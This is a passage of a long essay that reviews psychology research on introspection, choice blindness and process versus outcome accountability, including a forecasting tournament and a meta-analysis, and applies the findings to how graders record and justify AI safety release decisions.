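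Some participants explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might praise her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so the explanations sometimes reflected the real decision. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. A reviewer who trusts a memo because it is specific and assured is relying on qualities that didn't distinguish the two kinds of explanation here.

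The effect also occurs with taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly swapped the contents of the containers, and had them taste or smell their supposed choice again while explaining it. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reviews earlier work and reports that many people miss such switches even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

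These experiments show that people can invent reasons fluently, but not that they usually do. An expert who had spent a week on a file would surely notice if someone replaced a refusal with an approval, but might miss a smaller change. If an assistant, human or AI, drafts the memo from the file and includes a sensible reason that the expert never considered, the expert may sign it and come to believe it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

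### How much people do know about their reasons

Philosophers and psychologists have disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion for decades. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed one of Nisbett's own experiments and reached the opposite result. Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, in which shoppers explained their choice of stockings, is still in dispute. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on this example have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

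The strongest reply is an experimental paper, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute. The researchers estimated the weights and shortcuts separately, by fitting mathematical models to the choices.

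The two sets of weights agreed well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Those who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report using one as those who had not.

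This accuracy seems to come partly from people's inside knowledge of how they chose, not from good guesswork alone. The researchers showed other people all of someone's choices and paid them to work out that person's weights and shortcuts. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. That counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that even correct reports come only from general theories that happen to be right.

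Yet the two sides disagree less than they seem to about when reports are accurate. Every attribute in the 2025 studies was visible, labelled and an obvious reason to prefer a home or a film, and Nisbett and Wilson also expected accurate answers in that situation. Nobody secretly tried to influence the participants, and no audience favoured some reasons over others, whereas Wilks's auditors had to contend with a partner's view.

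A reader of a decision record might therefore put some trust in a grader's statement that feasibility counted more than novelty, but should conclude very little if the grader doesn't mention the launch date. Where a grader scores hundreds of reports, a company could also use the 2025 method, fitting weights to the scores and comparing them with the weights the grader claims to use. The company can't do this for a single release decision.

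### What a late record is still good for

Some parts of a late record don't depend on the author's self-knowledge. A list of the tests staff had run by Monday, with the model version and results for each, can come straight from dated files. It is most useful if someone compiles it before anyone knows how the release turned out. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes research by Stephen Walmsley, who found that pilots judged past decisions partly by how they turned out (outcome bias) and saw what happened as more predictable than it had been (hindsight bias). If the model causes harm in March, an ambiguous test result from January will look like an obvious warning, and a fixed list at least lets reviewers see what else staff knew at the time.

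Outsiders can also test stated reasons that did not influence the decision. If the manager writes that the model failed every attempt at a dangerous task, a regulator can check whether that is true and whether it is enough to justify the release, even if the manager was really thinking about a competitor. But the check can show only that this decision was defensible, not that the manager's way of deciding will produce a good one next time.

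Notes made during the work can help with that. Psychologists who asked people to recount their thoughts after finishing a task found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task they tried. The invented grader who gave an unworkable laboratory plan 6 out of 10 might have left notes like these: "10:40, step four looks wrong, ask about the enzyme. 11:30, heard launch is Thursday. 14:00, no reply about enzyme, literature review is good, going with 6." The memo for the file, written a week later, might give only the plan's merits. Even if the memo were accurate, a reviewer would need the notes to learn that the grader never resolved the doubt about step four.

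Graders may write their notes as tidily as the memo if they expect their managers to read them. They could save dated notes that nobody can later edit and that only an independent reviewer can open, for a sample of cases or after an incident. They would still write the memo, with the notes at hand, and mark anything in it that they had learned or thought of since the decision.

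## Matching the demand to the kind of judgment

Asking experts early to justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know tends to make them consider more of the evidence. This helps when they are likely to overlook something, but does harm when one fact nearly settles the question and most of the others are irrelevant.

### Accountability and irrelevant facts

Tetlock and Boettger deliberately created the harmful situation. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some were told only this, while others also read irrelevant facts, such as that Robert plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he calls himself cheerful, and that he has never dated one person for longer than two months. The researchers counted a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group had judged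 it worthless for the prediction.

Two more groups read extra facts that did matter. For one group, these facts pointed the same way as the study hours, so the Robert who studied 31 hours also found his courses extremely interesting. For the other group, they pointed the opposite way.

Half of the students knew before reading anything that they would be interviewed on tape about how they formed their impressions. The researchers promised the other half anonymity. Everyone could predict 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if the facts seemed useless, so the distance of a prediction from 3.0 shows how much weight a student gave the evidence.

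| Facts given besides study hours | Answering to nobody | Expecting an interview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Irrelevant | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Relevant, pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Relevant, pointing the opposite way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

*Average distance of the predicted grade from 3.0, in grade points. Each figure comes from 20 students.*

Irrelevant facts moved both groups' predictions towards the average, cutting the distance by more than four-fifths for the accountable students and by a little under half for the others. On these figures, an accountable person would predict about 3.6 for someone who studies 31 hours a week, but about 3.1 after also reading about the tennis and the dating. Accountable students who read irrelevant facts ended up almost as close to the average as those who read real evidence against their first impression (0.11 away, compared with 0.08).

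Accountability made the students respond more to everything in the file, including the parts they should have ignored. If they had simply been playing safe, because an average grade is easy to defend, their predictions would have stayed closer to 3.0 whatever they read. Instead, when accountable students had only the study hours to go on, their predictions were as far from 3.0 as the other students' were, and when extra facts pointed the same way, their predictions were further from it. A second task, about how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, gave much the same pattern.

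Before predicting, the students spent five minutes writing down their thoughts, and the notes suggest that the extra effort went into interpreting personal details. One accountable student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sport has plenty of energy, which would help. Conscientious people come up with inferences like these when they expect to have to explain their judgment.

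Accountable students' notes also scored higher for integrative complexity (2.10 against 1.50 among those who read irrelevant facts). In that group, students with more complex thoughts tended to make predictions closer to the average (r = −0.46). Adjusting statistically for complexity reduced the effect of accountability but did not eliminate it, so complex thinking is probably only part of the explanation.

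Tetlock and Boettger doubted whether dilution is always a mistake. Statistically, it is, because if tennis is unrelated to grades, knowing about it should not change the prediction. But people rarely mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a student who receives a list of facts from a researcher could reasonably assume that someone chose them for a reason. Dilution occurred even though the instructions warned everyone that the information might not be useful.

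If this explanation is right, the most harmful material is irrelevant material that seems relevant. Tetlock and Boettger expected no dilution from facts that nobody could connect to the question, such as methane storms on Jupiter. A thorough literature review would be much more likely to dilute judgments of a laboratory plan that cannot work. However, it is not settled that accountability makes dilution worse. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's (2021) doctoral thesis on accountability, refers only to "some evidence" and cites two other papers as reasons for doubt.

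### Rules and remembered cases

Extra thought can fail because of irrelevant facts. It can also fail because people can reach a judgment in more than one way, and a demand for reasons may improve only one of them. De Langhe's *Contingencies*, another doctoral thesis, gives the example of two experts who both predict that a new mobile phone will sell moderately well. One reasons that the long battery life will help and the awkward software will hurt. The other bases the prediction on the phone's resemblance to one that came out a few months earlier and sold moderately well.

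Psychologists call the first expert's method cue abstraction (a cue is any feature that helps predict the outcome) and the second's exemplar-based judgment. Plainer names for these are rule-based and case-based judgment.

Adding up the effects of separate cues works only if each cue has the same effect regardless of the others. In De Langhe's example, a flashy colour might help to sell a phone with a music player but put off buyers of a phone with an extra-powerful battery for business use. Judging from memory of similar cases works whether or not the cues affect one another, as long as similar cases have similar outcomes.

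In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested which of these methods accountability improves. In their first study, 131 students predicted the popularity of simple phones for elderly people. They made 120 predictions and saw the right answer after each one. The phones differed in three features, such as colour, and each feature came in two versions. For half of the students, popularity followed a simple sum, apart from a little random noise:

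popularity = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

Here a, b and c are each 1 or 0, depending on which version of the feature the phone has. For the other half, the researchers took that sum, S, and bent it into a curve:

popularity = 7 − ⅔ × (S − 4)²

With the simple sum, a phone with all three features set to 1 scores 7 and a phone with all three set to 0 scores 1. With the curve, both score 1, and the phones in between score up to 7. The four phones with any given feature set to 1 average 4.65 there, and so do the four with it set to 0. A student who compares blue phones with red ones will therefore find no difference in average popularity, because colour matters only in combination with the other two features.

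The researchers held every student accountable for either process or outcome. They told the process group that an interviewer would ask how they had made their predictions, and that only the quality of their explanation would count. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count. Process accountability led to smaller errors than outcome accountability when popularity was a simple sum of the features (p < 0.05), but made no detectable difference when the features interacted.

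A second study, with 87 students, replicated both results. On the simple sum, the average error was about 10% lower under process accountability than under outcome accountability (2.46 versus 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 10). A third study, with 86 students, used only a simple sum, this time of four features, and the error was about 19% lower under process accountability (1.38 versus 1.71).

In the second study, nearly all of this gain went to students who did worse on a test of abstract reasoning, and in the third, to students who described themselves as less analytical. The other students did about equally well under either kind of accountability. Specialists in a technical field may resemble these other students, though nobody in these studies was a specialist.

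In the third study, de Langhe and his co-authors also fitted two mathematical models to each student's predictions, one that added up features and one that compared each phone with remembered phones. Among the less analytical students, the adding-up model fitted better under process accountability. The kind of accountability had no detectable effect on the fit of the memory model. This supports the researchers' explanation that having to explain a method encourages people to look for rules but does not improve their memory of cases.

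Tasks with interacting features differ from the others in more than difficulty, although the students did make larger errors on them. This difference is easy to confuse with a difference in complexity, since a meta-analysis comparing process and outcome accountability sorts tasks by complexity.

The advantage on simple sums may also be smaller than the original studies suggest. Sluga repeated the phone task with students from the same university's pool of volunteers, after one of the original researchers had reviewed the materials. The process-accountable students were again more accurate on average, but the effect was about half as large, and the data were compatible with no effect. Adding worthless features to the phones did not detectably change the advantage. This need not conflict with Tetlock and Boettger's results, because Sluga compared two kinds of accountability with each other,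 not with no accountability. Sluga's students also saw the right answer after most of their predictions, so they could learn which features to ignore, while Tetlock and Boettger's students were never told Robert's grades.

### Giving reasons compared with giving none

In the phone studies, every student was accountable for something, so the process group may have done better only because expecting to be judged on accuracy made the other group worse. Two experiments with volunteers in Berlin and Basel included a comparison group that did not have to explain anything.

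The 144 volunteers in Berlin looked at pictures of imaginary bugs and estimated how poisonous each one was from the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. The four features multiplied each other's effects, so the task suited memory better than adding up the features. Everyone made 250 practice estimates and saw the right answer after each one. One group also had to justify 20 of these estimates, chosen at random, in enough detail for another person to arrive at the same estimate. They knew from the start that they would have to do this, but not for which estimates. A second group instead stated how much poison each feature contributed, also for 20 estimates, and a third only made estimates. All three groups then judged each of 15 new bugs four times, without seeing the right answers.

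The researchers had expected justification to push people towards adding up the features and so to make them less accurate. It did neither. The measure they used for this, the Bayes factor, needs some explanation because it does something that an ordinary significance test cannot. If a test finds no significant difference, there may be no difference, or there may be too little data to detect one. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses directly:

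Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 1 means that the data are equally probable under both hypotheses. By convention, values above 3 count as moderate evidence for an effect and values above 10 as strong evidence, while values below about 0.33 and 0.1 count as moderate and strong evidence that there is none. In Berlin the Bayes factor for an effect on accuracy was about 0.18, both during practice and on the new bugs, so the data were about five and a half times as probable if justification had no effect as if it had one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 85% confident that there was no effect. That figure is approximate because it depends partly on how large the researchers' software assumed any effect would be. The evidence that justification did not change people's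 strategies was much stronger, with a Bayes factor of 0.002.

In Basel, 110 people did the same task, except that the features now combined by simple addition. De Langhe's results suggest that justification should help here, but it did not. On the new bugs, the Bayes factor for the hypothesis that justification improved accuracy was 0.091, so the data were about eleven times as probable without an improvement. The practice data were less clear, because they counted against an improvement (0.209), but a test for an effect in either direction gave 0.56, which is too close to 1 to mean much.

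In both experiments, having to justify an estimate did make people slightly less sure of it than of the estimates before and after it. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in Berlin. The quality of people's explanations was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their estimates, and most explanations mentioned only superficial features of the bugs.

Asking for reasons may still help in other cases. Having to justify 8% of one's estimates to a stranger is a weak demand, and everyone earned money for accuracy, so even the people who gave no reasons had a motive to concentrate. But the demand resembles a rule that graders give written reasons for a random sample of their scores. Such a rule takes few resources, and on this evidence it may make graders a little less sure of the sampled scores without making those scores any better.

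### Judgments that are hard to explain

Some judgments rest on knowledge that people can use but find hard to describe. A doctor may sense that a patient is very ill before being able to say why. Demanding reasons could make the doctor's judgment worse, because it may lead the doctor to rely on whatever is easiest to put into words.

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested this possibility in the laboratory. Thinking explicitly about reasons worsened people's judgments on a task the researchers classed as intuitive and improved them on one they classed as analytic. They measured quality objectively in the intuitive task, so the decline was not just a matter of taste. However, the study concerned thinking about reasons, not having to present them to someone else.

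De Langhe describes an experiment by Wilson, Hodges and LaFleur (1995) that suggests how the harm might come about. People formed an impression of someone from 14 descriptions, and the researchers then planted either positive or negative thoughts about that person. Some participants had to analyse why they liked or disliked the person, and others had to recall as much of the person's behaviour as they could. The planted thoughts had much more influence on those who analysed their reasons, while those who recalled the behaviour stayed closer to their original impression. When an expert writes down reasons, a recent conversation might influence the judgment in the same way.

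DeCaro and colleagues (2011) videotaped people while they learned to sort items into categories. Being videotaped hurt their learning when they had to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words, but made no difference when a simple rule was enough. The people on camera seem to have tried out explicit rules instead of relying on intuition. Justifying estimates did not have this effect in the bug experiments. The Berlin researchers suggested that this may be because if-then rules are easier to invent for sorting things than for estimating a number.

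Clinical prediction is closer to professional work. Ruscio's *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (2000) started from the finding that clinicians predict less accurately than a statistical formula and are too confident in their predictions. In an experiment with 112 people, accountability made confidence match performance better under some conditions, but it was unrelated to accuracy. Accuracy varied instead with need for cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Ruscio emphasised restructuring the task, and choosing and training the people who make predictions.

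Accountability also changed confidence without improving accuracy in the bug experiments. This change is useful only if the new level of confidence is more appropriate. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students were also less confident than the others, but they lost some of their confidence in the study hours, which were good evidence.

Ruscio's starting point suggests a possible problem for rule-writers. If a judgment consists of adding up known factors, a formula can often make it at least as well as an expert. Process accountability may therefore seem most likely to improve the judgments for which an organisation needs experts least.

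### Which of these a safety assessment resembles

None of these experiments involved AI safety, so we can only infer which of their tasks a safety assessment resembles. An assessment probably contains several kinds of judgment, and the evidence supports different conclusions for each.

Some parts of the judgment are close to following a rule, such as checking whether staff tested the version of the model the company is going to release, whether every planned test ran, and whether any score passed a limit the company had set in advance. Asking for reasons here is unlikely to do harm, but a checklist would cover most of what is needed.

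The central question is how dangerous the model is, and judging that looks more like the tasks in which cues interact. The same knowledge of biology adds less danger in Fable 5.2 than in Mythos 5.2, because Fable's safeguards limit users' access to it. Nobody can say how much danger a given test score indicates without knowing who will have access to the model and what the safeguards will block.

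Laboratory plans have the same structure. Suppose a plan has five steps, and an expert thinks four of them have a 90% chance of working and the fifth has none. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.9⁴ × 0, which is zero, but averaging the steps gives 72%, which sounds promising. The invented grader who gave an unworkable plan 6 out of 10 was in effect averaging.

Asking such a grader to explain the method could be a useful reminder of a rule the grader knows but isn't using. De Langhe's studies might suggest otherwise, but the students in them had to learn from feedback how the features interacted, while a biologist already knows that a plan fails if any one step fails. The experiments don't settle this, and the answer probably depends on whether the question leads the grader to list the plan's merits or to look for its weakest step.

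Comparison with past cases is a poor substitute because it requires many similar cases with known results. A safety team has at most a handful of earlier models, and it may not know how dangerous those were. Readers could tell from the rise in the graders' time estimates since Opus 5.5 that something had increased, but not what either estimate meant for real-world danger.

In another way, a grader is most like the students who had to predict Robert's grades. The file is long, much of it has little bearing on the question, and the grader doesn't learn the right answer afterwards. In the experiment, irrelevant details diluted discouraging evidence about as much as encouraging evidence. But alarming results are usually rarer than routine ones in a safety file, so padding is more likely to dilute them. If a model gives real help with one dangerous step, twenty pages about its polite refusals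 on unrelated topics shouldn't make that result less worrying, but they may sway a careful grader who expects to be questioned. Twenty failed attempts by the model at the same step, however, should change the verdict, because they are evidence about the danger.

The way Tetlock and Boettger chose their facts suggests a possible remedy. When they asked people directly whether Robert's tennis was useful for predicting his grades, most said no, but other students, who had to make a prediction, used such facts anyway. So a company could have someone check each item in the file and mark those that bear on the question before the grader sees the file and gives a score. The experiment didn't test this, and it gives a lot of power to whoever does the marking, so the grader would need to be able to look at the unmarked items.

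Safety teams also have to think of new ways to misuse a model, which depends more on imagination than on weighing evidence. Sluga's thesis includes experiments testing the prediction that people judged on results would solve more insight puzzles than people judged on their method. One such puzzle is to correct a false sum made of matchsticks by moving one of them. The findings were mixed, with some preliminary support from puzzles about finding a word that links several others. In an earlier set of studies, Eskenazi had found that people judged on their method did worse at the word puzzles than people who were not held accountable at all. This evidence is weak, but there is little harm in letting a team collect ideas for attacks without defending each one, and asking for reasons only when someone decides which ideas to test.

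## Assessing the process, the outcome or both

Graders who expect questions about their scores need to know whether the company will assess their method, the accuracy of their scores, or both. For years most psychologists favoured assessing the method, but their evidence came largely from short laboratory experiments. In a ten-month experiment, people who answered for their results made more accurate judgments than people who answered for their method.

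### Why psychologists preferred to assess the process

One argument for process accountability is that results depend partly on luck. An expert can reason well and still be wrong, so a company that looks only at results rewards lucky people and punishes unlucky ones. Criticism of a method is also easier to act on than criticism of a result. A hospital that learns its staff are skipping handwashing knows what to change, which it wouldn't know from a rise in its infection rate alone.

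The main experimental support comes from a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, in which people judged other people's attitudes. Some participants expected an interview about how they had made their judgments, while others could earn a bonus for good ones. According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but doesn't show them how, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Another explanation is that outcome accountability makes people too anxious to think flexibly, whereas people who answer for their method can feel safe if it is defensible.

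Other experiments had similar results. Process accountability made people more attentive and more thorough in searching for information, and de Langhe and colleagues found that it reduced errors when the right answer was a simple sum.

Patil and her co-authors noticed a flaw in many of these comparisons. People who expect an interview may feel that the researchers value what they think, a signal that people who expect only a bonus don't get. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from feeling respected.

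The term "outcome accountability" also covers two different demands. Sluga points out that some experiments require people to justify their result, as in a negotiation study whose participants wrote a report defending the deal they had struck. In others, researchers score the result and ask for no explanation. A rule requiring experts to justify their decisions can impose only the first demand, so experiments that only score the result are less relevant to it.

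In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) object more broadly that nearly all of this research used single sessions, so people had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The tasks were also stable, and the experimenters knew the right answers and could say in advance which method would find them. People who concentrate on the method would be expected to do well under those conditions.

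### Why results might be the better thing to assess

A method that worked last year may stop working. Suppose a bank's fraud team follows a checklist, and criminals change their tactics. If the analysts are judged on whether they followed the checklist, they can go on approving the new frauds and truthfully say they did everything right. Judging them on the frauds they miss gives them a reason to look at those cases and try something else.

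Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to work better at first, because established practice protects beginners from obvious errors. In the long run, they expected outcome accountability to work better when conditions keep changing. They cite a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which pilots held accountable for outcomes got better at improvising when conditions changed than pilots held accountable for their process.

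Letting experts depart from established practice can also lead to worse judgments. Patil and her co-authors describe a 1986 experiment in which researchers gave participants a rule for making their judgments. Participants who were held accountable for accuracy were less likely to use the rule and tried to find something better. Whether this was enterprising or overconfident depends on how good the rule was and how much of the remaining error was due to chance.

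### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues tested these expectations between August 2014 and June 2015, in the fourth year of a forecasting competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes or both equally. They had recruited these forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. 94% had a degree and 58% had postgraduate training, so they were closer to working experts than the students in most accountability research were.

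The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015, and whether any European Union country would have a confirmed case of Ebola before June. For each question they gave a probability and could write down their reasons. They could change their forecast until the question closed. Some worked alone and others in teams, but the effects of accountability did not detectably differ between the two groups.

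Everyone first took the same 90-minute online course, which taught them, among other things, to look up how often similar events had happened before, adjust their forecasts as time passed, and review their past mistakes. Earlier versions of this training had improved accuracy. The outcome group could therefore use the same advice as the process group, which removes the baseball batter's problem, but nobody would grade the outcome group on whether they followed it.

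#### How the researchers scored each group

For the process group, the researchers calculated a monthly score from 0 to 100. Half of it was based on activity: how many forecasts a person made per question, the links in their written reasons, their clicks on news stories, and the comments they had marked as especially useful. The researchers chose these measures because people who did more of these things in the previous three years had tended to forecast more accurately. They told the forecasters roughly how they had built this half of the score, but not which activities counted.

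The other half came from peers, forecasters in a separate part of the tournament who had taken the same training and were not competing with the writers. They rated the written reasons from 1 to 5, based on how much the reasons helped with their own forecasts and how insightfully the writer had applied the training. The researchers removed the writer's identity and probability estimate, and adjusted for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient. On average, about 11 people rated each text.

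These writers knew the standard but not the readers' views on the question, which is close to the arrangement that seems most practical inside a firm. The tournament did not measure whether knowing only the standard made writers more self-critical.

The outcome group received Brier scores. In the paper's example, someone puts the probability of an event at 75%, and the event happens. The score is

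(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. Someone who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

The researchers scored forecasts for every day a question was open and averaged the results. If a forecaster says 75% for the first 10 days and 95% for the next 20, and the event happens, the daily scores are 0.125 and 0.005, and the average over the 30 days is 0.045. Forecasters therefore gain by updating as soon as the evidence changes. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, with equal weight.

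#### What the groups achieved

To compare the groups, the researchers averaged the probabilities that everyone in a group had given and scored this combined forecast.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings that changed a reader's forecast | Lone forecasters who stayed in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% | 86% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% | 82% |
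| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% | 78% |

*Lower Brier scores are better. The scores cover 135 questions.*

The process group did significantly worse than the other two groups. For a forecaster who gives the right answer the same probability on every question with two possible answers, a score of 0.28 corresponds to a probability of 63%, 0.30 to 61% and 0.33 to 59%. That is a modest difference for ten months' work, although it could matter to an organisation that makes hundreds of forecasts.

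Among individual forecasters, the difference was smaller and less certain. Those accountable for their process were slightly less accurate than those accountable for their outcomes by the Brier score (p < 0.05), but a measure that doesn't square the errors showed no detectable difference. The researchers found no difference in accuracy between individuals in the hybrid and outcome groups.

The timing of the questions mattered more. On questions early in the season, individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate, but on later ones the outcome group was more accurate. Process accountability did not give the early advantage that the researchers had expected.

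Process accountability did help people share what they knew. The raters could change their own forecasts after reading someone's reasons, and they did so about 29% more often when the reasons came from the process group than when they came from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate. The changes helped by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons.

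This result bears on the second purpose of a decision record, which is to serve people other than its author. But the process score rewarded writing that raters found useful, and the researchers sent the process group examples of highly rated reasons, so these forecasters were practising the skill that the researchers then measured. The result shows that writers respond to this kind of scoring, but it doesn't show that any demand for reasons will have the same effect. Persuasive reasons are also valuable only when they are mostly right, as they were here.

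### How far to trust the tournament

The three groups got different feedback and were held accountable for different things. The outcome group learned its Brier scores whenever one of its questions closed, about three times a month. The process group learned how the questions had turned out, but received a detailed breakdown of its Brier scores only after the season ended.

So the outcome group may have pulled ahead because it had better information about its mistakes. Both explanations fit the hybrid group, whose members received accuracy scores and also answered for accuracy. Both also predict a gap that grows over the season, because people need time to learn from scores and to improve their methods. An experiment could easily separate the two explanations by giving everyone accuracy scores while assessing some people only on process. Until then, organisations that assess process would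 be wise to tell their experts how accurate they were, since the scores may explain much of the outcome group's advantage.

The process score may also have rewarded the wrong things. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the training guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. One likely reason is that rewarding the habits of good forecasters makes those habits more common without making everyone a good forecaster. A safety team could run into the same problem by counting how many documents an assessor cites. Thorough assessors may cite more documents, but adding ten citations to reach a target doesn't make an assessor more thorough.

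Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they could try only one version of each kind of accountability, and that different guidelines might have worked better for the process group. They also explain that the tournament was well suited to learning from results, because it asked many questions that always had a clear answer, and people found out within months whether they had been right. AI safety decisions rarely have these advantages.

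Drop-out also complicates the comparison, because among people working alone, 22% of the process group left, compared with 14% of the outcome group. If the less committed forecasters left, the process group that remained may have been better as a result, making the gap look smaller than it was. But if able people left because they disliked the scoring, drop-out would have widened the gap.

#### Accountability compared with none

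The tournament also seems to show a large benefit from accountability of any kind. A group that answered to nobody scored 0.41, compared with 0.28 for an outcome-accountable group. These scores are equivalent to putting 55% and 63% on the right answer, respectively.

This comparison is weaker than the one between process and outcome. The unaccountable forecasters used a separate website, had joined through media coverage and faced fewer entry requirements. The paper is also unclear about whether people were assigned to this group at random. Its methods section describes random assignment within that website, but its results section states that assignment to the unaccountable group was not random. Either way, the unaccountable forecasters had no training and no feedback on their forecasts.

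Training alone probably doesn't explain the gap. In the main experiment, outcome-accountable forecasters without training scored 0.27, about the same as those with it. The lack of feedback remains a plausible cause. Chang and colleagues calculated that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did, but they had to borrow the unaccountable group as a baseline, so the figure deserves little weight.

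Other studies comparing accountability with no accountability are less encouraging. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports a series of studies on unpredictable or politically charged tasks. Accountability generally did not improve performance on these tasks and sometimes worsened it, although certain types helped in some contexts. The experiments with imaginary bugs, published as *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no gain in accuracy either.

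#### The case for assessing both

In the tournament, forecasters under hybrid accountability were individually about as accurate as the outcome group, and their reasons persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's did. The researchers had worried that people might struggle to meet two standards at once, neglect one of them, or put off deciding, but they found no sign that the two standards overwhelmed anyone.

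They tested only an equal weighting of process and outcome, and suggest that the weights should depend on the people, the task and how reliably good procedure leads to good results. For an organisation whose experts make many judgments with clear answers, equal weights seem a reasonable start. A company could, for example, score a team's predictions of how its models will perform on tests next month, and have colleagues separately rate the team's reasons.

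### What the pooled experiments show

In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), nursing researchers at the University of Haifa combined the results of experiments that directly compare the two kinds of accountability. They searched five databases up to November 2020 and included nine experiments, among them the tournament, from seven papers.

Taken together, the experiments showed no clear difference between process and outcome accountability. The standardised difference was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03), where negative numbers favour outcome accountability. When the researchers divided the tasks by complexity, outcome accountability was better on the six complex tasks (−0.48, conventionally a medium effect) and process accountability was better on the three simple ones (0.96, a large effect).

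Several problems make the evidence weaker than it appears from the two numbers, so it may not support a rule of assessing the process for simple work and the outcome for complex work.

#### A low threshold for complexity

Two doctoral researchers in nursing scored each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity: how many actions it needs, how much those actions depend on each other, and how much cause and effect change along the way. Tasks could score up to 9, but none scored above 3, and the tasks that the researchers called complex scored 2 or 3. Forecasting world politics for ten months got the same total as predicting the popularity of phones. Coming up with ideas for new products scored 0 and counted as simple.

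The phone task also shows how crude the division between simple and complex tasks is. Its entry in the meta-analysis has 87 students, which matches de Langhe and colleagues' second study. That study included both simple sums and interacting features, and process accountability helped only with the sums, but the meta-analysis classifies the whole entry as complex.

#### Disagreement between the experiments

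Sorting the tasks by complexity left most of the disagreement between experiments unexplained. I², which estimates the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones.

With so much disagreement, an average can describe none of the experiments well. The confidence intervals also make the averages look more certain than they are, because they are about as narrow as they would be if every experiment had measured the same effect. A rough correction multiplies their width by

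√(1 ÷ (1 − I²))

which is about 3.5 for the complex tasks. The reported interval for those tasks runs from −0.62 to −0.33, and the corrected one from about −1.0 to 0.0. The advantage of outcome accountability on complex tasks could then be large or close to nothing. For the simple tasks the corrected interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, which still favours process accountability but rests on only three experiments.

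#### What the analysis left out and got wrong

The meta-analysis doesn't include the 1996 experiment that did most to establish the case for process accountability. The experiment met the criteria, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had not published the averages and standard deviations needed for the calculation, and the Haifa researchers could not contact them. From the tournament, the meta-analysis includes only the 422 process- and outcome-accountable forecasters who worked alone, not the larger number who worked in teams.

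The table of included studies contains several mistakes. It lists 207 and 215 people in the two tournament groups, which reverses the figures in the tournament paper. It repeats 207 and 215 for the second entry of a computer simulation from 2007, whose first entry has only 44 and 46. For an experiment on job interviews, it lists 80 people in the outcome group and none in the process group. The numbers in the table add up to 1,362, but the text gives a total of 1,080.

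These are probably slips in the table that did not affect the results. If the simulation's second entry had 90 people, like its first, and the interview experiment had 50 people in its process group instead of 0, the total would be exactly 1,080. The width of the overall confidence interval also fits the smaller total. For two groups of similar size, with N people altogether and a difference near zero, the interval should extend on each side of the estimate by about

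1.96 × √(4 ÷ N)

That is 0.12 for 1,080 people and 0.11 for 1,362, and the reported interval extends by 0.12.

Another problem is that the nine results may not be fully independent. The simulation is counted twice, and the labels "first time" and "second time" suggest that the same people did it both times. Two entries on predicting how job applicants will perform have identical group sizes, so they may also share participants.

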